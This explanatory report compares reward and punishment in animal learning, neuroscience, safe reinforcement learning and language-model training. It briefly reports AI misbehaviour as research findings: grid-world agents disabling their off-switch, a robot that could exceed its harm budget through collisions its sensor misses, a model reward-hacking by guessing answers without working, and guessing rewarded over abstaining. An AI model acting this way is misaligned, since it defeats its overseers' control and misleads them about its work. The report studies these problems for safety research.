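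However, the dogs in the aversive group were slower to every position, including the two where they already knew what to expect. Vieira de Castro and colleagues suggest that these dogs both expected the food less and valued it less. They might also have been slower runners or warier of a strange room. The owners had chosen the schools, and the groups differed in age and breed. Half the dogs in the aversive group were sheepdog, pinscher or schnauzer types, compared with five of the 42 in the reward group. The researchers checked for effects of age but lacked the data to correct for breed, and they state that the study can't establish cause.

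Casey, Naj-Oleari and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs are more pessimistic if their owners use two or more aversive training methods*, addressed some of these problems. They compared 50 pairs of dogs matched for breed, age, sex and neutering. In each pair, one owner reported using at least two aversive methods and the other reported using none of the aversive methods listed. The two groups ran equally fast to the positions they had learned, but the dogs with aversive training were slower to reach two of the three in-between positions. This is better evidence of pessimism than a difference at every position would be. It doesn't show whether the training or the pessimism came first, because a fearful dog may be harder to manage, which could lead its owner to use harsher methods.

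It is also uncertain how well the test works. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies, of which only these two compared aversive with reward-based training. When one team tested the same 15 dogs repeatedly, the reliability of their scores was between 0.01 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect consistency. In another study, differences in the dogs' ability to learn locations accounted for 56% of the variation in their speed. Low reliability makes a real difference between groups harder to detect, and differences in learning ability could create a false one.

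In one randomised experiment in the review, Giulia Cimarelli and colleagues trained 30 dogs without aversive methods. The dogs that received food for only some of their correct responses became more pessimistic than those that received it every time. This makes the contrast between reward and punishment less clear, because a missing reward can evidently count as a bad outcome for a dog, as it does for the corridor robot that finds no prize.

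The main experimental result in favour of punishment comes from Johnson and Wynne (2024), *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, which tested ways to stop dogs chasing a moving lure. Dogs that received shocks from a collar stopped within two ten-minute sessions and held back in three of four later tests. Two groups trained with food were still chasing after five sessions and failed all four tests. The shocked dogs yelped, but the researchers saw no other signs of distress. The experiment doesn't show whether the dogs became more pessimistic. *Professional dog trainers’ perspectives on training methods* (2026) treats it as the notable exception in a literature, much of it correlational, that otherwise favours rewards. The result fits the older work on rats, in which strong, immediate punishment quickly stopped a behaviour the animal enjoyed.

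### Good and bad surprises in the brain

The brain handles good and bad surprises somewhat differently. The dopamine neurons that signal prediction errors fire only about five times a second at rest, so a good surprise can raise the rate several times over, but a bad one can only lower it to zero. How long the neurons stop firing may partly indicate how bad the result was.

Dopamine affects two pathways through the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. In the standard model, the direct or "Go" pathway promotes an action and the indirect or "NoGo" pathway holds it back. A burst of dopamine strengthens the Go pathway through D1 receptors, while a dip strengthens the NoGo pathway through D2 receptors. Because the pathways are separate, an animal could learn well from good results but poorly from bad ones, or the reverse.

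Parkinson's disease provides a way to test this because it destroys dopamine neurons, and the usual medication raises dopamine levels. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, in *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), tested 30 patients and 19 healthy older people. Participants chose between two symbols at a time and saw after each choice whether it was correct. In the easiest pair, symbol A was correct 80% of the time and symbol B 20%. The researchers then paired A and B with other symbols and gave no more feedback. People who had learned mainly from good results should be best at choosing A, and those who had learned mainly from bad results should be best at avoiding B.

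Patients off medication were better at avoiding B than at choosing A, and patients on medication showed the opposite pattern. The model predicted both results, because low dopamine weakens the bursts, while medication keeps dopamine high enough to fill in the dips. But the patients learned and were tested in the same state, so the drug could have changed how they chose instead of what they learned. Tamara Shiner and colleagues separated the two stages in 2012 and found that medication mattered mainly at the time of choosing.

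The bad result in this task was the word "incorrect", which is closer to Thorndike's "wrong" than to Estes's shock. Pain also involves other brain systems, including the serotonin neurons in the helplessness experiments. The dopamine evidence therefore supports an asymmetry between better and worse results than expected more strongly than one between pleasure and pain. The next section describes computational models that keep separate channels for the two.

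### Reward and punishment as messages

When one person punishes another, the punishment also shows what the punisher wants. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people rely on this when they train others. A teacher who treats feedback as reinforcement should choose rewards whose total is highest for the right behaviour, while one who treats it as communication only needs to mark each action as right or wrong.

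The task was to train a virtual dog to reach a door by following a path, without walking through a garden. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for a step forward along the path, −1 for stepping into the garden, 0 for moving back through it and +1 for returning to the path. A dog can repeat this loop forever and gain 1 each time. But a dog that treats each number as a comment on its latest step learns the right route from the same feedback.

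Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured communicative feedback. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) had earlier found the same preference, both when people judged single actions and when they trained a learner over time. This preference gives another reason, besides trainers' bias towards praise, for the reward loops that Knox and Stone found. It may also explain why their short-sighted agents coped well with human trainers, since such agents nearly treat feedback as a comment on each action.

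In *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* (2020), participants also expected a punishment that conveyed disapproval but left the offender no worse off to be as effective as one that imposed a loss, and in some situations they preferred it. These experiments measure what people expect of a learner, which may differ from how a real child or dog responds. But Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that learners do interpret feedback from others differently from rewards and penalties that just happen to them. For example, a burn from a stove teaches a child about the stove, while a parent shouting "no" beside it can also teach the child what the parent wants, a lesson the child may apply to the iron.

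## Agents given a separate signal for harm

An agent that learns from a single number has no separate record of harm. Designers have tried several ways to treat harm differently, from a small change in the learning rule to a second signal with its own limit.

### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

The smallest change is to use two learning rates, one for positive prediction errors (α₊) and one for negative ones (α₋). Suppose a route earns +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the rates are 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones. When the agent's estimate is 0.5, a good result raises it by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and a bad one lowers it by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The estimate therefore hovers around 0.5, although the true average is 0. With the rates swapped, it settles around −0.5. In general, the level for this gamble is

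V = (α₊ − α₋) / (α₊ + α₋)

The agent with the higher learning rate for bad surprises values the route as if the bad result came three times out of four. It still values a certain result correctly, because the errors shrink to zero at any learning rate. It would therefore choose a certain loss of 0.2 over a gamble that breaks even on average. This bias remains however often the agent tries the route, unlike the hot stove effect, which comes from trying an option too few times.

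Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier developed this into a general method in 2002. They multiply positive prediction errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the agent's caution. In the gamble above, the estimate settles at −κ, so when κ is close to 1 the estimate is close to the worst outcome. They proved that their versions of standard algorithms converge under the usual conditions. A later paper, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, passes the prediction error through a curve instead, and its agents reproduce the different attitudes to risk that people show towards gains and losses.

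*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) also describes direct evidence from people. In an experiment by Yael Niv and colleagues, participants learned about options whose outcomes had the same average but varied by different amounts. A model with two learning rates best explained their choices, and the participants who avoided risk were those who learned faster from bad surprises.

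Unequal rates are a crude protection against harm, however, because they apply to any result that is worse than expected, whether or not it is harmful. With the cautious rates, an agent values a gamble between 9 and 11 at 9.5, so it prefers a guaranteed 9.6 even though neither result of the gamble hurts anyone.

### Two streams of feedback

Split Q-learning separates rewards from penalties, rather than good surprises from bad ones. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the future reward from each action in each state, written Q(s, a), assuming the agent takes the best available action afterwards. The agent in *A Story of Two Streams* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2020) keeps one table of estimates for rewards and another for penalties, and picks the action whose two estimates have the highest sum. Four settings control how heavily the agent weighs new rewards and new penalties, and how well it remembers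 old ones. Lin and colleagues named some combinations of settings after disorders, but warned that these are only loose models. The "Parkinson's" agent, for example, multiplies each new penalty by about 100.

According to the abstract, the split agents consistently outperform ordinary Q-learning, but the paper's results are mixed. In 100 randomly generated gambling problems, ordinary Q-learning beat the standard split version 63 times to 37, and it beat every disorder-inspired version by a wider margin. In a card game where the decks with the largest wins also have the largest losses, the two best agents gave penalties more weight than rewards.

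In the video game *Pac-Man*, where the player eats dots and avoids ghosts, the split agents did better than plain Q-learning under fixed rules and in three versions where the rules could change every ten games. The changes switched off rewards or penalties, multiplied them by 100 or reversed their sign. One agent, which remembered penalties fully but gave rewards little weight, spent the game hiding in a corner far from the ghosts. It ignored the dots beside it, even though it lost a point with every step.

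Adding two separate predictions can also mislead an agent. Suppose an action leads to a fork where the left path has a prize of 10 and a penalty of 20, and the right path has neither. The fork is worth 0, because the agent's best choice there is to go right. But a split learner adds the highest future reward, 10 from the left path, to the smallest future penalty, 0 from the right path. It therefore values the fork at 10, which neither path offers.

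### How MaxPain works

Earlier work, including *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013), had separated the prediction of rewards from the prediction of penalties. MaxPain, an algorithm that Elfwing and Seymour introduced in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), also assumes the worst about future harm when it predicts penalties.

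The algorithm first splits each reward r into a positive part r₊ and a negative part r₋, one of which is always 0. It then moves two estimates towards different targets:

Q₊(s, a) → r₊ + γ max Q₊(s′, a′)

Q₋(s, a) → r₋ + γ min Q₋(s′, a′)

The first target assumes that the agent will next take the action with the most reward to come, and the second assumes that it will take the action with the most harm to come. The agent then chooses actions using a weighted combination of the two estimates. The designer can change the weights later without discarding what the agent has learned about reward or harm, which Vamplew and colleagues claimed as an advantage of keeping objectives separate.

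Predicting penalties with a minimum spreads warnings further than a maximum would. Suppose a pit carries a penalty of 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. With a maximum, the agent would learn −5 for the step into the pit but 0 for the step up to its edge, since it could still turn back from there. With the minimum, the step up to the edge gets −4.5, and the step before that −4.05. Early warnings help an agent that is still exploring, because such an agent often takes the wrong action next. But they also make the agent avoid some places it could pass safely. With equal weights, the two predictions for the fork add up to −10, so MaxPain avoids it.

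Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a version of the task where a car must rock its way out of a valley. They report much safer behaviour and substantially better learning early in training. Lin and colleagues found that MaxPain did poorly in *Pac-Man*, though it narrowly had the highest average win rate in their gambling problems. They also describe its updates differently from how later papers by robotics researchers do, so they may have tested a slightly different algorithm.

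### Robots with two value functions

Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, replaced the maximum and minimum with an adjustable operator that can also take values between them. In two small test worlds with no positive rewards, penalties spread properly only when the operator was set towards the minimum. Their method also stores experiences for the two value functions separately, because an agent that avoids harm well collects few examples of it. This improved a simulated wheeled robot's navigation in mazes.

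The two value functions in these designs learn largely separately. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang and Uchibe connected them by penalising the reward-seeking policy for differing greatly from the harm-avoiding one, and by using the reward-seeking policy to guide learning about penalties. They report that learning was safer and more stable than with three earlier methods, including their own from 2024, and that performance on the task was competitive.

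A separate signal for harm can also make an agent less overcautious. In *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* ("Safe reinforcement learning considering reward and punishment"), Takumi Aotani describes a robot that had to push an object. An ordinary learner emphasized safety so much that it never learned to do this, while one with separate values for reward and punishment learned the skill and was equally safe.

The benefit depends on how the designer gives rewards and punishments. *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework* (Kobayashi, 2021) combined separate values for reward and punishment with a discount that shrinks future rewards quickly at first and more slowly later. In 50 trials of each task, this method did better than ordinary discounting at balancing a pole, where reward was continuous and punishment came only with failure, but worse at swinging up a jointed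 arm, where punishment was continuous and reward came only with success.

### How much weight to give fear

Assuming the worst can also model anxiety. Mahajan and Seymour describe work by Samuel Zorowitz and colleagues in which an agent values the next state by mixing the values of its best and worst actions. The more weight the worst action has, the farther fear spreads from the danger, until the agent avoids places where it could easily stay safe. MaxPain uses the same mechanism to protect an inexperienced robot.

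In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues proposed that fear should count for more when results are hard to predict. Their agent learns ordinary values and, separately, how much punishment to expect in each place. The expected punishment pushes it towards a built-in withdrawal response. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the strength of this push and rises with the average size of recent prediction errors.

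Mahajan and colleagues compared fixed and flexible weights over 1,000 episodes in a grid with painful cells. Raising a fixed weight to 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agent slower to reach its goal. At 0.9, the agent neglected its goal and did badly on both pain and speed. The agent with the flexible weight was almost as safe as the one at 0.5 and much faster. Its weight fell as it learned but settled at about 0.42, because one move in ten still went wrong at random. They also tried the flexible weight in the maze from the original MaxPain experiments, with similar benefits.

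They then tested whether people do something similar. In virtual reality, 28 participants chose whether to touch or withdraw from a jellyfish, and a wrong choice could lead to a mild but painful electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the shocks were random in the first half of the experiment and avoidable in the second. Participants received an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials, compared with the roughly 120 they would have received by guessing.

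The direct measures of choices and reaction times gave no statistically significant result. The support for flexible fear comes from a model comparison, in which the flexible version fitted people's behaviour better than the fixed one. Uncertainty only ever fell during the experiment, so practice or fatigue might account for some of the change. Mahajan and colleagues don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary, since a single system more sensitive to punishment might behave the same way.

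### Bans and limits

An agent can also treat harm as a yes-or-no signal and remember it permanently. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, while the second gives 5 for 800 attempts, then −10 for the next 800, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. A Q-learning agent with a fixed learning rate keeps switching between preferring the second action and avoiding it. Ameloot's algorithm instead rules out an action permanently after its first aversive signal, and also rules out any action that can lead to a state where no permitted actions remain. If some way of behaving avoids every aversive signal, the algorithm will never rule it out.

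This guarantee is useless if every action sometimes does harm, because the algorithm then rules out all of them. Some tasks also require a little of what the designer wants to avoid. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), a robot hand must press a block with more than 5 newtons of force, and a separate "pain" signal penalises sudden increases in force. The hand can press gently, but it can't complete the task without applying some force.

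Designers can allow a limited amount of harm by setting a budget. In a constrained problem, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost, and must find the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected total cost and d the budget. To limit the risk of a disaster, the designer can give a cost of 1 for entering a disastrous state that ends the episode. The expected cost is then the probability of disaster, which is how *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) formulates the problem.

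### A price and a limit

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns a reward of 10 with an average of 0.2 collisions, or a slow route, which earns 6 with none. The limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per trip. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward is 6 + 4p and it has 0.2p collisions on average. The largest p within the limit is 0.5, so the best policy is to choose randomly between the routes with equal probability, which earns an average reward of 8.

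A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty for each collision can't get this result reliably.

| Penalty per collision | Fast route | Slow route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6 | Always fast |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | All mixtures equal |
| 30 | 4 | 6 | Always slow |

With a penalty below 20, the robot exceeds the budget, and with one above 20, it gives up reward that the budget would have allowed. At exactly 20, it has no reason to prefer the coin toss to any other mixture of routes. A penalty also has to be adjusted when the rewards change, whereas a limit on harm does not. If parcels become twice as valuable, a robot with a penalty of 30 switches to the fast route on every trip, but the budget still allows that route on only half of them.

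Most methods for solving such problems search for the right price during training. They use the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The agent adjusts its policy to raise L, while the program raises λ whenever the cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below 0, when the cost is under budget. In the example, the robot starts on the fast route with λ at 0. Its collisions exceed the budget by 0.1, so λ climbs until it passes 20 and the robot switches to the slow route. Then λ falls, the robot switches back, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over training, the robot uses the two routes in the right proportions, but the final policy may use only one route. The designer can fix this by saving several policies during training and drawing one at random for each trip.

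A constraint on the finished policy doesn't prevent collisions during training. *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* mentions two methods that address this. Constrained policy optimisation takes small steps while checking the constraint, and the other method uses an emergency stop. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei compared methods on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. Constrained policy optimisation often exceeded the limit on harm, while the simpler Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within it but earned considerably less reward than agents without a limit.

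The budget applies to an average, so the coin-tossing robot has twice the permitted rate of collisions on half of its trips. An owner who wants no collisions can express that exactly with a budget of 0, which was not possible with any finite penalty for the taxi earlier in the report. Mahajan and Seymour point out that a constraint requires a measurable cost. If a sensor counts the collisions, the robot can stay within its budget by having collisions the sensor misses.

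### Penalties for side effects

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which events are harmful. A designer who asks a robot to fetch a box may not think to mention the vase in its way. Researchers have therefore looked for general penalties on changing the world more than the task requires.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one in 2018, called relative reachability. It compares the actual state s with a baseline state b, which represents what would have happened otherwise:

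penalty = (1/N) Σₓ max( R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0 )

Here N is the number of possible states, and R(b, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from b to state x. The designer multiplies the penalty by a number β and subtracts it from the reward. Suppose half of all states contain an unbroken vase, each step carries a penalty of 1, and knocking the vase over would save the robot two steps. Breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable, which adds a penalty of 0.5β, so the robot walks round it if β is above 4.

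If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop changes that people make, such as eating a meal. If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own useful work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems in small grid worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

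Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2019, looks at the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's reward for action a becomes

r(s, a) − λ Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

where each Qᵢ is the value the agent could obtain if it had a different reward, i. These extra rewards can be random. Breaking a vase changes how well the agent could do at many of them, while walking round it changes little.

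The researchers tested attainable utility preservation in five small worlds, where an agent could push a box irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, undo its own rescue or interfere with a passing object. The penalty produced the desired behaviour in all five, whereas relative reachability failed to stop the agent from disabling the off-switch. Relative reachability penalises only the loss of options, and an agent that can't be switched off keeps more options. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

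In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to SafeLife, a much larger world of growing and changing patterns. With only one randomly generated extra reward, their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

Doing nothing never incurs a penalty under either of these step-by-step comparisons, so a large enough penalty makes inaction the best policy. A smaller one may not solve the problem, because the formulas penalize wanted and unwanted changes alike. Suppose the robot with the vase also gets a reward of 1.5 for making an omelette, and breaking an egg rules out as many states as breaking the vase. The robot cooks only if 0.5β is below 1.5, so β must be below 3, but protecting the vase requires a β above 4. To get both behaviours, the designer would have to specify that breaking eggs is acceptable, which is the kind of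 instruction the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Aran Nayebi built on attainable utility preservation in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). His design has five separate signals, in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The signals are weighted so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety violation stays within a bound even if the agent has learned each signal with small errors. This ranking protects the off-switch without relying on the impact penalty. But low impact also ranks above the task, so a robot asked to make an omelette could do so only if breaking an egg did not count as an impact.

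## Rewards and penalties in the training of language models

With verifiable rewards, such as those DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a right answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one either 0 or −1. A score of 0 still penalizes a wrong answer, because the usual training methods compare each answer's score with those of the model's other answers.

### Scoring answers against each other

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight. Each answer then gets a score based on its reward r:

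A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. Suppose one of eight answers is right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a score of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66, but the scores are the same. Withholding a reward therefore has the same effect as a penalty under this scoring, and training makes each of the seven wrong answers less likely.

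A reward of −100 for wrong answers would give the same scores, because subtracting the average removes any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. When only two rewards are possible, the designer chooses which answers are better, but how severely the others are punished depends on the model's success rate.

| Right answers out of 8 | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
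|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Every token in an answer receives the same score. If a solution has nine correct steps and an error in the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. Pan and colleagues argue that credit is hard to assign to individual steps because the only reward comes at the end. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, assigns credit more finely by training a value function that provides a separate baseline for each token.

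Both methods also limit how much the model can change on one batch of answers. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training stopped lowering the probability of a token from a wrong answer once it had fallen by 20%, and stopped raising the probability of a token from a right answer once it had risen by 20%.

### Learning from successes or failures alone

Ordinary training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two improves the model. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on its right answers, each with a reward of +1, and another only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. They had to stop subtracting the average reward, because when every reward is the same, the subtraction makes every score 0.

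They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the models generating eight answers per problem. They then tested the models on other MATH problems and on two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

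| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers counted at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On a single attempt, the model trained only on failures did almost as well as the one trained with GRPO, although it was never rewarded for a right answer. It also kept the untrained model's ability to solve nearly every MATH problem in 256 attempts, while the model trained only on successes lost 5.7 points. The AIME results are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

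The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with its optional long reasoning stage switched off. Training on failures alone raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it already achieved with the reasoning stage on. Training on successes alone did not help, and it lowered the scores on MATH and AMC. The model already had the ability but rarely used it with the reasoning stage off, and rewarding its usual answers made it more likely to repeat them.

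### What happens to a single word

At each point in an answer, the model gives every possible next token a raw number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues worked out how one wrong answer changes them. If the answer contains token y, with probability π(y), then apart from the step size

the logit of y changes by −π(y) × (1 − π(y))

the logit of any other token v changes by +π(y) × π(v)

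A right answer reverses both signs. Suppose a model's next word is "add" with probability 50%, "subtract" with 30% and "count" with 20%. Adding leads to a wrong answer, while subtracting and counting are both valid methods. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| | Add (wrong) | Subtract (right) | Count (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After a penalty for "add" | 41% | 36% | 23% |
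| After a reward for "subtract" | 44% | 37% | 19% |

The penalty makes both valid methods more likely, whereas the reward makes the one the model tried more likely and the other less likely. Over many such rewards, one method crowds out the rest. This improves the model's results when it has a single attempt but worsens them when it has 256 attempts and needs different ideas.

The factor 1 − π(y) protects words to which the model assigns a high probability. If a wrong answer contains a word with a probability of 99%, such as an ordinary piece of grammar, the factor is 0.01 and the word's probability hardly changes. Training on failures also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. Designers sometimes add a bonus for variety, which lacks this protection. It lowers the probability of any word that is much more likely than the rest and raises the probability of implausible ones.

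According to the formula, training on failures moves probability mostly to tokens that were already likely, so it relies on what the model already knows and is of little use to a model that lacks that knowledge. Zhu and colleagues found that performance fell when they continued training on failures alone for hundreds of steps. This decline did not occur with the mixture that gave right answers a weight of one tenth.

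### Where later studies disagree

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models and confirmed the effect on variety, which they measured as entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens rather than a few. Training on right answers alone made entropy fall quickly and answers become shorter, while training on wrong answers alone kept entropy high and made answers longer. The lengths probably differ because a reward strengthens whichever short approach worked, while a penalty only discourages the approach that failed.

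The two teams disagreed about whether training on failures alone is enough. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which both teams used, training on either successes or failures helped, but training on both helped more. Training on failures alone matched standard training only when the model had 32 attempts. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from another model's worked solutions, training on either successes or failures alone made reasoning worse.

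When the third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, trained only on right answers, it learned to guess the final answer without any working, a form of reward hacking. Training only on wrong answers eventually made it produce garbled text. Each penalty moves some probability away from likely tokens, and without rewards to move it back to sensible tokens, some of it ends up on nonsense.

Part of the disagreement may come from how intensively each team trained. Tang and colleagues ran 300 steps, with batch sizes that allow 16 updates per batch of answers, compared with four in the earlier study. Later updates on a batch use answers that the current model might no longer give. Zhu and colleagues also saw a decline after long training on failures, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

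Unlike mathematics problems, most questions people ask a language model do not have right and wrong answers. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Baidu, trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended medical questions in Chinese. The reward combined the answer's format, its overlap with a reference answer, its similarity in meaning to that reference, and another model's assessment of the reasoning. The researchers counted an answer as positive if its reward was at least the average of its group of four, and as negative otherwise.

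Entropy and length changed as they had in mathematics. Which model did better depended on the measure of quality. On the broader of the two test sets, the model trained on negative answers shared more words with the reference answers than the model trained on positive answers did (0.194 against 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1). But an AI judge, which scored accuracy, completeness and safety among other things, gave it 0.544 and the other model 0.783. A patient would probably care more about what the judge measured, if the judge is reliable.

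| | Zhu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | Mathematics | Mathematics | Open-ended medical questions |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Failures alone | About as good as both together | Usually worse than both together | Closer to the reference, but rated lower |
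| Preferred weight of right to wrong answers | 1 to 10 | 1 to 2 | About 1 to 5 |

All three teams recommend giving failures more weight than successes, though they differ on how much. The ratio of 1 to 5 is the least certain. It did best on urology, the smaller medical field, but not on the broader test set. On the urology questions, a ratio of 1 to 20 did much worse than 1 to 10 or no positive answers, which is hard to explain unless results vary widely by chance between training runs.

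The models are also all Qwen networks, including the DeepSeek one, which DeepSeek trained further. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen models gained the most from random rewards, so a method that relies on what a model already knows may work unusually well on them.

### When probability drains from good answers

In the example with three methods, the penalty for a wrong answer raised the probability of both right ones, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose "subtract" is the only right token, and the model writes "add" with probability 60%, "subtract" with 30% and "guess" with 10%. It tries "guess" and is penalized. By the same formula, "guess" falls to 8.8%. The most likely token gains the most, even though it is wrong, so "add" rises to 61.4% while "subtract" falls to 29.8%.

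One such step does little damage, and a model that keeps learning from fresh answers will soon try "add" and be penalised for that too. The danger is greater when a model learns from a fixed list of answers, as in direct preference optimisation. The model trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and learns to increase the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the ratio rises from 1 to 5, but both answers become less likely and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged.

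In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Noam Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of the training pairs, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. Training made the rejected refusal less likely, which also made the preferred one less likely because the two were so similar. The model therefore complied more often.

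Right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem also share many steps. In a 2025 study of GRPO, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Wenlong Deng and colleagues found that the probability of right answers sometimes barely rose, or even fell, during training. They attributed this to penalising every token of a wrong answer equally, and reduced the penalty on the tokens where it most lowered the probability of right answers. Penalising failures is therefore safest when they have little in common with the successes.

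### Why models guess

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why models continue to state false things confidently. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected reward is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

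Group scoring strengthens the effect. If a model abstains seven times and guesses correctly once, the guess scores +2.65 and each abstention scores −0.38. A wrong guess among seven abstentions is not penalized, because all eight rewards are 0.

The errors start earlier, when the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but developers want good results on standard tests, and those tests reward guessing. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave some.

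OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
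| Points per 100 questions, 1 point off for each error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −k. A model with probability p of being right expects p − k(1 − p) from answering. This is above 0 only if

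p > k / (1 + k)

When the penalty k is 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% when k is 3 and 90% when k is 9. When k is 0, guessing is always worthwhile. The size of this penalty changes which behaviour is best because abstaining gives the model a third option. With only two possible rewards, setting the lower one to 0 or −1 does not affect which behaviour is best.

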